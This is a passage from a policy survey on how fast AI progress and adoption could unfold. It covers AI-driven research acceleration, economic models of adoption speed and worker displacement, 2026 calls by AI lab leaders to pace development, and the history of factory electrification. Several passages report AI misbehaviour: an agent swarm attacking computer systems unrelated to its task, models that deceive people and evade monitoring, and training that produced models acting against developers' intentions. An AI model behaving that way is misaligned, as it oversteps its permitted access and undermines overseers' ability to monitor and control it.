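METR, by contrast, credits AI assistance with most of Anthropic's doubling. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), the Forethought researcher Davidson takes the doubling as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but only as moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. The doubling counts against the view that extra research labour is of little use without more computing power, though a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Some algorithms also show their full benefit only in very large training runs, so researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find fewer improvements than past progress suggests. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson argues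 that this effect is probably small but asks companies to publish the data needed to check.

People have kept one advantage over AI agents, which is choosing what to work on, but it may be shrinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than people half of the time and a model tested in April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities are becoming harder to measure, which makes outsiders more likely to recognise any self-sustaining acceleration only after it has started.

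### What an acceleration would affect first

An AI system could become excellent at AI research without becoming equally useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow capabilities have to feed back into research for AI to keep improving itself. Narayanan draws a similar distinction between work that a computer can score automatically and work that nobody knows how to score.

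Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Software, mathematics and some areas of chemistry could advance rapidly while messier fields moved slowly. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. This roughly fits the idea that AI has so far advanced mainly in tasks that are easy to check, though slow adoption would produce the same result. Narrow progress might also spread. An AI system searching for better algorithms could discover a way for models to learn new jobs from a few examples, which would quickly make them useful in many fields.

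Cunningham and colleagues think that if an acceleration did reach the wider economy, its speed could raise the cost of adjustment. Workers who lose their jobs gradually can move into new ones as these appear, but a sudden wave of job losses may leave many people looking for work in the same places at the same time. Regulators, courts, democratic procedures and infrastructure might also fall behind. These expectations are reasonable, but the paper does not estimate how much more a faster transition would cost.

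Falling behind could do lasting damage if somebody exploited the delay. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a period of rapid change might temporarily give political elites more power, which they could use to capture the institutions meant to restrain them. The gap between companies could also widen. A lead of a few months is modest when AI improves slowly, but during an acceleration it could give a laboratory far greater capabilities than any of its rivals.

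### Objections to the compressed century

Some research steps take a fixed amount of time, no matter how clever the researcher is. A field can advance ten times as fast only if the steps AI cannot shorten take up no more than a tenth of the time the whole process takes today. Drug development is far from meeting this condition, since by Narayanan's figure the trials alone would fill the whole accelerated decade. AI could help doctors test more drugs at once and choose better candidates, but it could not make a five-year study of side effects finish in six months. Laboratories, power stations and chip factories also take time to build and require land, materials and permits.

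MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that slow experiments would hold back some fields, so probably not every field would make a century of progress in a decade. But this gives little reassurance about the dangers that concern them most, because attackers need not wait for trials or permits. Physical delays could even increase attackers' advantage, if software threats arrived years before defences that had to be physically built.

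Another objection is that speed may be the wrong thing to worry about. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) discusses two accounts of slow catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could gradually lose influence as AI replaced them in the economy, culture and government, until institutions no longer served human interests. Kasirzadeh describes smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, that add up until society collapses. If either account is right, thirty years of gradual change could end as badly as three years of rapid change. Extra time helps only if people notice the problem and respond.

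Jedlička thinks societies would respond. He argues that both accounts include feedback that worsens the harm but leave out the strikes, protests, elections and laws through which societies resist. There are early signs of this resistance. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, Cunningham and colleagues report. Resistance like this might slow AI enough for institutions to keep up. But Jedlička also expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause social upheaval by itself, possibly before the technology arrives, and governments would have to deal with that too.

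Institutions could also use AI to work faster, for instance by having it draft rules or process applications in government. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that AI advisers might help a great deal, and they want developers to build and test tools for forecasting, negotiation and decision-making before the acceleration starts. Even if an adviser can summarise a thousand pages in a minute, a cabinet still has to debate the summary and a parliament still has to vote. Leaders could save more time by letting AI decide, but they would give up some of the control they were trying to keep.

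Some decisions would also come too early for this kind of help. A new weapon might appear before anyone had an AI system trustworthy enough to advise on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that agreements to share power are feasible only if people begin work on them before an intelligence explosion. They therefore recommend spreading data centres and chip production across several democratic countries now, and starting early on laws for digital beings and for claims to resources in space.

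## The view that the speed of change should be managed

The third view is that how fast AI develops and spreads is partly a matter of choice. Governments already influence how quickly firms adopt a technology, through taxes, liability rules and licences. A few companies build the most capable models, so they could in principle agree to go more slowly. Such measures can give societies more time to adapt, though they fall outside Bernardi and colleagues' definition of adaptation.

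Economists who study whether the speed of change should be managed have mostly asked how fast firms should adopt AI, while the public argument in 2026 was mostly about how fast companies should develop it.

### The same destination at different speeds

Suppose two countries eventually automate the same fifth of their jobs, one over thirty years and the other over three. Levy Yeyati models the transition and concludes that the faster country can end up permanently worse off. A comparison of the two economies only before and after the transition might show little difference.

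The model uses the logistic curve described earlier, in which a is the share of eventual AI use already reached and κ sets the speed. It adds ī ("i-bar"), the share of all workers whose jobs AI eventually takes over. The share of the workforce that loses its jobs each year is then

new displacement = īκa(1−a)

Adoption is fastest at the halfway point, so displacement peaks there, at īκ/4. Doubling the speed doubles the peak but leaves the total unchanged. If AI eventually displaces 20 percent of workers, the three reference cases give these peaks:

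| Transition | κ per year | Peak displacement, share of workforce per year | In a workforce of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual (30 years) | 0.15 | 0.7% | 0.7 million |
| Compressed (10 years) | 0.44 | 2.2% | 2.2 million |
| Fast (3 years) | 1.46 | 7.3% | 7.3 million |

The 20 percent is only an example. Levy Yeyati's own worked example uses 35 percent, which would make each peak 1.75 times as high.

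In the model, a displaced worker stays unemployed and retrains until one of two things happens. The unemployed find work that AI cannot do at a yearly rate ρ (rho), and they give up for good at a yearly rate μ (mu):

change in unemployment = new displacement − (ρ + μ) × unemployment

The first rate depends on institutions such as training schemes, and the speed of AI does not affect it. Fast adoption raises the second rate by discouraging people in two ways. When people lose their jobs faster than the system can place them, the queue grows and retraining seems less worthwhile. Wages in the remaining jobs also fall, because everyone who retrains competes for the same limited set of tasks.

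In the worked example, AI displaces 35 of every 100 workers. When the adoption speed κ is 0.15, as in the gradual transition, about 7 of the 35 leave the labour force permanently. When κ is 1, which takes AI from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual use in 4.4 years, about 15 leave permanently. Under fast adoption, wages in the remaining jobs are lower for the first 33 years. They are higher after that because fewer people are left to compete for those jobs, so comparing only wages in year 40 would make the fast transition look better.

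Firms adopt AI too quickly in this model because they do not bear all the costs. A company that automates its accounts department counts its own savings and expenses, but has no reason to count how its layoffs lengthen the queue for people laid off by other companies. In the example, the best speed is a κ of 0.36, at which adoption takes about 12 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. Levy Yeyati compares this with a market speed of 0.90, at which the same rise takes just under five years.

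Better retraining raises the best speed of adoption, because the system can place more people before they give up. Levy Yeyati therefore recommends building up retraining before letting adoption accelerate. Retraining places added after the queue peaks help much less, since people are most likely to give up when the queue is longest. Companies can also keep workers out of the public queue by retraining them for other jobs in the same firm. Whether governments can expand retraining enough is an empirical question outside the model.

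### A simpler queue

A cruder example, not part of Levy Yeyati's model, shows the effect of speed. Out of 100 workers, 20 will lose their jobs to AI. Training, job search and hiring can together place 2 displaced workers a year in new jobs, and nobody gives up looking for work.

If the job losses are spread evenly over thirty years, two people lose their jobs every three years and find new ones at once. If the losses are spread over ten years, two people lose their jobs each year, which is as many as can find new ones, so there is still no queue. If they are spread over three years, nearly seven people lose their jobs each year and only two find work. The queue then reaches 14 by the end of the third year and takes seven more years to clear, and a displaced worker waits three and a half years on average.

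The ten-year and three-year transitions both place two people a year in new jobs for ten years. In the three-year transition, workers lose their old jobs earlier but don't start new ones any sooner. They gain nothing from the extra speed, so any gain to society has to come from AI's output.

Job losses would not be spread evenly. If they followed the S-curve, the queue would be less than one person in the compressed transition and about 10 in the fast one, because some people would lose their jobs before or after the busiest three years. Doubling capacity to 4 placements a year would also shorten the queue. With evenly spread losses, the queue in the fast case would then peak at 8 people and clear in two years. Avoiding a queue altogether would take more than three times the original capacity.

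### How much the model can support

In Levy Yeyati's model, the number of retraining places is not fixed like this. ρ is a rate per unemployed worker, so if twice as many people are unemployed, twice as many find work each year. Congestion does harm only by discouraging people. If ρ and the rate at which people give up, μ, both stayed constant, a share μ/(ρ+μ) of displaced workers would give up however fast the transition was. With ρ at 0.20 and μ at 0.02, that share is 9 percent.

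The permanent harm from rapid change therefore depends on how strongly workers react to long queues and falling wages. Levy Yeyati compares the assumed reaction to wages with research on the China trade shock, but leaves for later work a test across countries that adopt AI at different speeds. Real retraining systems probably fall between the two examples, because a college can take some extra students but not five times as many.

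The model also fixes in advance how much work AI will eventually automate. This isolates the effect of speed, but speed could change that amount. Firms that adopt AI slowly might find new tasks for their staff and displace fewer of them. Levy Yeyati partly allows for this in an extension where new kinds of work appear at their own pace. The faster they appear, the faster AI can spread without doing more harm than good.

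The gains from speed are assumed to be limited, because faster adoption brings the same increase in output sooner but does not make it larger in the end. This assumption is reasonable for a fixed set of office tasks. It is much less reasonable if AI speeds up research, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, because a delay would then also postpone later discoveries that build on earlier ones. If the gains kept growing with speed, the best policy might be to adopt AI as fast as possible.

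It is also hard to decide how heavily to count a person's permanent exit from the labour force. In the worked example, total income over a century from the jobs AI cannot do differs by only 0.7 percent between the slow and fast cases. Most of the harm from moving fast comes from a separate penalty for permanent exit, which represents effects such as worse health and lost skills. Levy Yeyati sets this penalty at five times the one for unemployment. If the two were equal, the case for going more slowly than the market would could disappear.

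The market speed of 0.90 is illustrative too. Levy Yeyati's range for κ, based on surveys of AI adoption, is 0.3 to 0.6 (roughly 15 to 7 years), which includes the best speed of 0.36. The model gives a good reason to expect firms to adopt AI faster than they should, but it does not show that they are doing so now.

### Temporary taxes on new technology

Gradual change can be preferable even when workers do not have to queue for new jobs. In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) study workers who move out of disrupted jobs at a constant rate, however many others are moving. Their pay falls while they are still in the old job, and they could not insure themselves against this beforehand. A tax on the machines that compete with them holds up their wages by making the machines more expensive. The government can phase the tax out as they move to other work.

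Lehr and Restrepo calculate that such a tax on the automation of routine American jobs, like data entry, should have been 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995 and then declined. In their least gradual scenario, it would have reached 1 percent by 2020. Automation lowered the welfare of affected workers by 1 to 3 percent, but with the tax they would have lost nothing and might have gained up to 1 percent.

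The best tax on Chinese imports was 5 to 10 percent from 1991 to 2000, falling to 1 percent as early as 2005. It would have helped much less. The affected workers would have lost somewhat under 9 percent instead of 9.5 to 12 percent.

The taxes last so long because workers leave disrupted jobs slowly. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that 2.7 percent of workers in disrupted routine jobs leave them each year, so half would still be there after about 26 years. In Levy Yeyati's example, displaced workers find new work at a rate of 20 percent a year. The figures are not directly comparable, because Levy Yeyati's workers have already lost their jobs while most of Lehr and Restrepo's still have one. But the best policy depends heavily on which rate is used. Colombia cut its effective tariffs by 37.5 percent within two years of 1990, and Lehr and Restrepo conclude that it should have kept a quarter of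 the original tariffs for a decade. The rapid cut would have been justified only if workers had moved at about 20 percent a year.

A small tax on a technology does little damage to production, because the first firms to give it up are those that barely benefited from it. Slowing the technology's improvement, by contrast, leaves every firm with a worse version, including those that benefit most. In both American cases, Lehr and Restrepo found no gain from slower progress, even when there was no tax.

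They also accept that direct help would be better than a tax if governments could tell exactly whose livelihood a technology had disrupted. In practice, these workers are hard to distinguish from people who lost their jobs for ordinary reasons.

A tax on AI would be harder to design than one on welding robots, since the same chatbot may replace one employee and make another more productive. Timing the tax would also be difficult, because a fast AI transition would be mostly complete in three years, whereas governments had decades to adjust a tax to routine automation.

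### Learning about the dangers

People may also want to go slowly because they don't yet know how dangerous a technology is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) imagine an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology such as AI. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and by then some sectors may be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove language models from the classroom even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

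Each year without a disaster is evidence that AI is safe. Suppose people initially think there is a 20 percent chance that AI can cause a disaster, and that if it can, the disaster has about a 10 percent chance of happening in any year. After ten years without one, they should lower their 20 percent estimate to about 8 percent. The best policy is therefore to adopt AI first in sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and move on to riskier ones as confidence grows. Under reasonable conditions, adoption starts slowly and speeds up later.

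Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster progress in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. They assume that a more capable AI system would do more harm if it went wrong. A short delay also sacrifices less when the technology improves quickly, because most of the benefits lie far in the future and a society that avoids disaster will still receive them. This result depends on the potential damage being large. If a sector would still benefit from AI after a disaster, faster progress could be a reason to adopt it sooner.

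Companies would adopt a transformative technology too quickly, because other people would bear part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that if governments cannot set such taxes, banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen may help.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes, mostly for simplicity by their own account, that society learns just as much when few firms use AI as when all of them do. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, examines what happens when people learn about harms through use. Learning through use generally favours faster adoption, because problems come to light sooner, and the case is stronger if people can stop using AI afterwards.

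The sepsis tool described earlier supports Gans's argument, since its failures became clear only once hospitals used it. But a trial in a dozen hospitals could have revealed them before hundreds adopted the tool. Other harms, such as the effect of AI-written propaganda on an election, might become visible only after millions of people had encountered it. Regulators therefore have to judge, for each use, how many people must try it before its dangers show, and whether those people could then return to how things were before. Small early trials make sense when a few people are enough and they can go back. Gans's argument is weakest where a harm appears only at large scale and nobody can undo it.

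### The 2026 calls to pace the frontier

These economic models are about adopting a technology. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in the technology itself (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

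Amodei thinks the pause that people called for in 2023 would have been of little use. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about how a dangerous system would behave. Current models can deceive people and break into computers, and researchers can study why. Amodei believes this research could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave researchers another year or two to do it before AI reached critical levels of ability.

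Amodei proposed that companies first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that others can check whether the companies keep their promises. Banks already have regulators working among their staff. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access. Amodei stressed that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe.

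*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon agreed and promised evaluators similar access. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also endorsed the call. By the next day, Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories had backed a slower pace within nine hours. None of this committed the laboratories to a particular speed. Berkowitz wrote that with so much money at stake, it was hard to imagine companies holding back, especially if they were unsure that their competitors would.

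In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and, more broadly, pace the development of the most capable models.

Limiting the speed of AI development requires a way to measure it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Pachocki wanted every company in the industry to promise not to pass a given level of loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

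Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. They reasoned that even a perfectly aligned system might be impossible to control if it far exceeded human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

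This would limit how capable AI can be, whereas Amodei mostly wants to limit how fast it improves. Altman and Brockman would relax the capability limit as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. The permitted speed of AI progress would then depend on how fast people adapt. If human understanding stopped improving and safety research stalled, AI would have to stop at the current limit, however long it had taken to get there.

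Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but described drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan's figures show that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 for overall capability, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

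Companies could also cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looked worse while its abilities stayed the same. Kaplan thinks they would lose almost nothing by doing this. Even honest companies would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. As 凤凰网 also reports, Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some of its recent incidents.

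Besides loss, Kaplan would track the overall ability of finished models, how well they evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. These are closer to what people are worried about, but harder to measure. Anyone with the model and a fixed sample of text can calculate its loss, while a test of whether the model evades monitoring is only as good as the testers' ideas about how it might do so. Loss could still be useful as one warning sign among several, but it would be too easy to get around as the only limit.

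### The case against slowing down

If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei expects, a slower pace will also mean that some people die waiting for treatments. Amodei says he wants AI soon partly because his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Supporters of pacing have to argue that the reduction in risk justifies these deaths, which is easier for a delay of months than for one of decades.

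Companies that slow down may also lose to less careful ones. Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China while seeking China's cooperation on safety. These aims may conflict, since China has less reason to join an agreement with a country trying to hold it back. Coordination between companies also faces legal obstacles, and Amodei says some forms would need government support.

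Some critics suspect the motives of the companies involved. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of seeking to stop openly released models and concentrate power in Anthropic. A common limit could favour today's leading companies by reducing competition from newcomers. Their warnings could still be right, but this is a strong reason to let outsiders set and check the limits.

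Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the proposals don't go far enough. He writes that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence in the hope that its rivals will copy its safety practices, which he considers badly inadequate. But he supports Amodei's demands that companies remain liable for harm and that American states remain free to pass stricter laws. If he is right, an agreement to slow down slightly could do harm by making a dangerous race look well managed.

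Another objection, drawn from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, is that slow diffusion already gives society time. But slow diffusion did not protect against the incident involving Hugging Face.

### Slowing development and slowing deployment

The economic models and the calls for pacing address different problems. Levy Yeyati gives governments a reason to slow the spread of AI through workplaces. That result does not support slowing research, and Lehr and Restrepo's findings suggest that slower research may be a costly way to protect workers. Amodei wants time for safety research, which a laboratory could give its researchers while firms continued to adopt the models already on sale.

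A government worried about both dangerous models and the effects of AI on office workers would need limits on development as well as rules on deployment. Rules on deployment offer little protection against a model that escapes from a test or helps its developers build a more dangerous one. Limits on development may do little for office workers if, as Narayanan thinks, present models could already transform the economy.

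A government managing the speed of change would also have to distinguish postponing a transition from slowing it. In a fast transition that displaced 20 percent of workers, a two-year pause beforehand would delay the displacement by two years but leave its peak at 7.3 percent of the workforce a year. Stretching the transition from three years to five would lower the peak to 4.4 percent.

A pause can still help workers if someone uses it to prepare. In the queue example, two years spent doubling the number of placements would reduce the longest queue from 14 people to 8. But a pause could backfire if companies kept improving models they were not allowed to sell. When the pause ended, firms would have much better systems to choose from and might adopt them all at once. Governments could reduce this danger by lifting restrictions sector by sector.

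## How long firms take to reorganise: electrification and AI

Any plan to manage the speed of AI needs an estimate of how fast firms would change without it. The best-known comparison is the electrification of American factories, which Narayanan and Kapoor use to support their forecast that the change will take decades. Nearly forty years passed between the first power stations and the surge in factory productivity that economic historians partly credit to electricity. AI may not take as long, because some causes of that delay have no equivalent in software.

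### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts running through the building. Belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. According to History News Network, this is why factories had many floors stacked around the engine, with belts that all ran at the same speed. Managers had to put machines where the shafts could reach them, even if half-finished goods then had to travel back and forth. They often had to stop the whole plant to change one department.

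Factory owners adopted electricity in steps. The simplest was to replace the steam engine with an electric motor and keep the shafts and belts. A shoe factory in Maine still worked this way in 1962, according to a former employee cited in Warren Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). Under "group drive", which remained popular until the 1920s, several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a group of related machines. Under "unit drive", each machine had its own motor and needed no shaft.

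Unit drive saved energy, but *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites an estimate by Devine that energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs. Moving materials accounted for more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill, so a better layout could save much more. Once power came through wires, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, on a single floor. Walls could be lighter because they no longer had to support heavy shafts. After electrifying, the US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building.

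The economic historian Paul David made this history famous in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer". New York and London had generating stations by 1881. At the turn of the century, electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) put the share at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. On the logistic curve, this is a κ of about 0.14, or roughly thirty years from 10 to 90 percent. Electrification therefore ran at almost exactly the pace of the gradual transition, after two decades in which factories hardly used electricity.

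For about three decades, total factor productivity in American manufacturing, which measures how much firms produce from a given amount of labour and capital, grew less than 1 percent a year. It then grew more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so David and Wright looked for causes that affected nearly all of manufacturing.

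They found two causes. One was the switch to unit drive and redesigned factories, and the other was expensive labour. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed it, and after 1920 hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. This gave employers a strong reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. Damron cites estimates that electrification accounted for between a quarter and a half of manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s. The timing of the surge therefore depended partly on a war and on immigration policy, so forty years is a poor estimate of how long factories needed to learn to use electricity.

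### What held the factories back

David and Wright attribute most of the delay before the 1920s to old equipment and buildings that still worked. An owner who had already paid for a steam engine and a building designed around it would gain from a new electric factory only if the savings covered its full cost. Electricity was also expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when the real rates charged by regional utilities fell substantially. That fall required political change as well as better generators, because utilities had to escape regulation by individual towns before they could build regional networks and attract enough investment.

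Damron tested such explanations on individual factories. The national manufacturing census records for these years no longer exist, but North Carolina's labour department published its own reports, which cover 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. When a mill electrified, its output per worker rose by about 10 percent and its total factor productivity by about 9 percent, relative to mills that did not electrify.

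A 9 percent gain per mill is small beside the national surge in productivity. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing rose by 76 percent over the 1920s, while electricity's share of factory power rose by about 30 percentage points. If every newly electrified factory had gained 9 percent, that would have directly raised productivity across manufacturing by less than 3 percent. Other industries may have gained more than cotton, but the gap is so wide that most of the surge probably came from something other than the first switch to electricity. Redesigning factories that already had motors is a good candidate.

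Damron's comparison of fully and partly electrified mills supports this. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced only about 1 percent more, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. Better managers may have been more likely to electrify fully, so the comparison doesn't prove that full electrification caused the gain. Damron also had no records of how the mills arranged their machines, so the case for redesign rests on ruling out other explanations. Electrified mills did not run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth, and having more machinery per worker explains little of the gain.

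The evidence that old plant caused delay is stronger. Mills with water power, which was very cheap to run once installed, were slower to electrify than mills with steam. The great majority of new mills used electricity after 1915, while many older ones still used steam. Of the 136 mills that entered the industry after 1919, only 19 did not use electricity, and three of those had bought an existing factory.

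The lack of power lines also limited electrification. In industries other than textiles, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity. Factories 30 to 70 kilometres away were no more likely to use it than those farther away. Five of the 19 late mills without electricity were in towns where no other mill had it.

The evidence on finance is weaker. In 1915, factories owned by corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than those owned by individuals. Within the same industry the difference was 9 points, and among factories with similar amounts of capital it was 3. Damron thinks owners without access to capital could not afford to electrify. But the figures would look much the same if electricity had paid off better in large factories, which could spread the fixed cost over more output.

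Places with less old equipment to replace electrified faster. The share of North Carolina cotton mills using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. At that pace, going from 10 to 90 percent would take about twenty years, compared with thirty nationally, though the comparison is rough because the state figure counts mills and the national one measures horsepower. By 1929, purchased electricity supplied 77 percent of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills but only 41 percent in Massachusetts, where the industry was older.

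Countries that electrified later could also copy what had worked elsewhere. Britain set up a central electricity board only in 1926 and built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the decade its factories used electricity about as much as American ones. But British productivity grew less, and David and Wright suspect that schooling was one reason. American employers could hire high school graduates who learned new routines easily, while Britain's apprenticeships were declining and nothing had replaced them.

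### Who gained from electricity

When cotton mills in North Carolina electrified, the highest wages they paid rose by about 4.5 percent for men and about 3 percent for women, while the lowest wages did not change. Damron suggests that the new layouts reduced the need for unskilled workers to carry materials around.

In Sweden, poorer people gained more from electrification. *Power for progress* compares people in parishes that did and did not adopt electricity in the early twentieth century. The network spread outwards from hydroelectric plants regardless of local conditions, so the comparison is less likely to reflect earlier differences between the parishes. People in parishes with electricity earned more on average and were more likely to have jobs related to it. Jayes's *Like moths to a flame* uses the 1930 census and finds that early access raised incomes particularly for people with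 low incomes and little education. VoxEU's *Electrifying equality* (2024) likewise reports that the benefits went to people at the bottom of the income distribution.

These results do not directly contradict each other, because Damron measured the highest and lowest wages inside a mill, while the Swedish research followed whole communities, including people who found new kinds of work. A labourer could gain from electricity by leaving a badly paid job, and Damron's wage figures would not show it. *Power for progress* also cites research suggesting that workers share in the benefits of new technology when education expands and institutions support labour. If so, who gains from AI will depend on education and labour institutions as well as on which tasks AI can do.

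### Which delays apply to AI

Of the causes that slowed electrification, the lack of a grid applies least to AI. AI reaches customers over the existing internet, so an accountant 70 kilometres from a data centre can use the same model as one next door. Companies still have to build the data centres, and according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), companies around the world will invest more than $1 trillion in AI this year. A shortage of chips or electricity could raise prices for every user, but it would not cut off whole districts as the missing power lines did in North Carolina.

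Finance should also matter less than it did for electrification, since a firm can pay for AI by the month. The price of a given level of AI capability has been falling about tenfold a year, by MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate. This makes it cheap to try AI on many tasks and stop if it fails. But the price of a model may be no more decisive than the price of power was in factories. If staff have to check everything an AI system produces, their time can cost more than the system.

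Old equipment will still slow the adoption of AI where AI has to work through machines. Old software causes a milder version of the same problem. For example, a bank that has kept its records in one system for thirty years cannot easily give an AI agent control of them. AI may also reduce this obstacle. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 32 percent of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. Such tools might also help firms replace old systems sooner.

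Among the causes of slow reorganisation, the need to learn a new way of working applies most strongly to AI. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) argues that a general-purpose technology, one used across most of the economy, needs new skills, forms of organisation, regulations and habits as well as new equipment. These typically take decades to put in place, and firms waste some of the effort on approaches that fail. In a Gallup poll of August 2026, only 26 percent of American employees said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for using AI.

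A firm may have good reason to put off reorganising while AI keeps improving. If it divides work between people and AI according to what this year's models can do, it may have to divide it again next year. Rapid progress in AI can therefore delay adjustment to it, at least in firms that can wait. But AI can also help with the redesign, which electric motors could not do. For example, an AI system can study how a company handles its invoices and propose a process with fewer steps.

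New firms avoid much of this. The new mills in North Carolina had no steam engines to write off, and companies founded around AI have a similar advantage. If AI spreads mainly through these companies, the speed will depend more on how fast they take customers from older firms than on how fast older firms learn.

### Access, daily use and reorganisation in late 2026

Lichtenberg reports that 25.0 percent of American establishments used AI in the latest Census Bureau survey, and 28.2 percent expected to use it within six months. The share using AI had been between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Earlier figures are not comparable because the bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services until November 2025, when it began asking about AI in any business function.

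Most American firms are small, so the share of firms using AI is a poor guide to how many people work with it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on the same survey, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32 percent, because the firms using AI employed more people than average. In a separate survey of individuals in November 2025, about 41 percent said they used generative AI for work (Allen, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, 2026).

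Other estimates are higher still. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 percent of businesses in a sample from the payments company Ramp paid for AI in September, and McKinsey's latest survey again put the share of users at about nine in ten. The census figure is the best guide to ordinary firms, because Ramp counts only its own customers' payments and over a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. However, only about 10 percent of the businesses asked replied to the census's detailed survey on AI.

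Gallup's polls of employees separate occasional from regular use. The figures for August 2025 come from Kemp, in *AI Use at Work Rises*, and those for August 2026 from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. The last column shows how long the rise from 10 to 90 percent would take on a logistic curve if growth continued at that year's rate and every employee eventually used AI that often:

| How often employees use AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 | Implied time from 10% to 90% |
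|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few times a year | 45% | 53% | 14 years |
| At least a few times a week | 23% | 32% | 10 years |
| Daily | 10% | 16% | 8 years |

Daily use is thus growing slightly faster than the pace of the compressed transition, and almost four times as fast as electric power spread through American factories. The estimate is rough, because rounding in the two polls alone would allow anything from about seven to ten years, and one year's growth is a weak basis for a curve. If many jobs never need AI every day, daily use has a lower ceiling and is closer to it than the table suggests.

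Many more employees have access to AI at work than use it every day. In August 2026, 49 percent of employees said their organisation had introduced AI tools to improve how it works, about three times the share who used AI daily. In technology, 44 percent of employees used AI daily, compared with 8 to 17 percent in most other industries.

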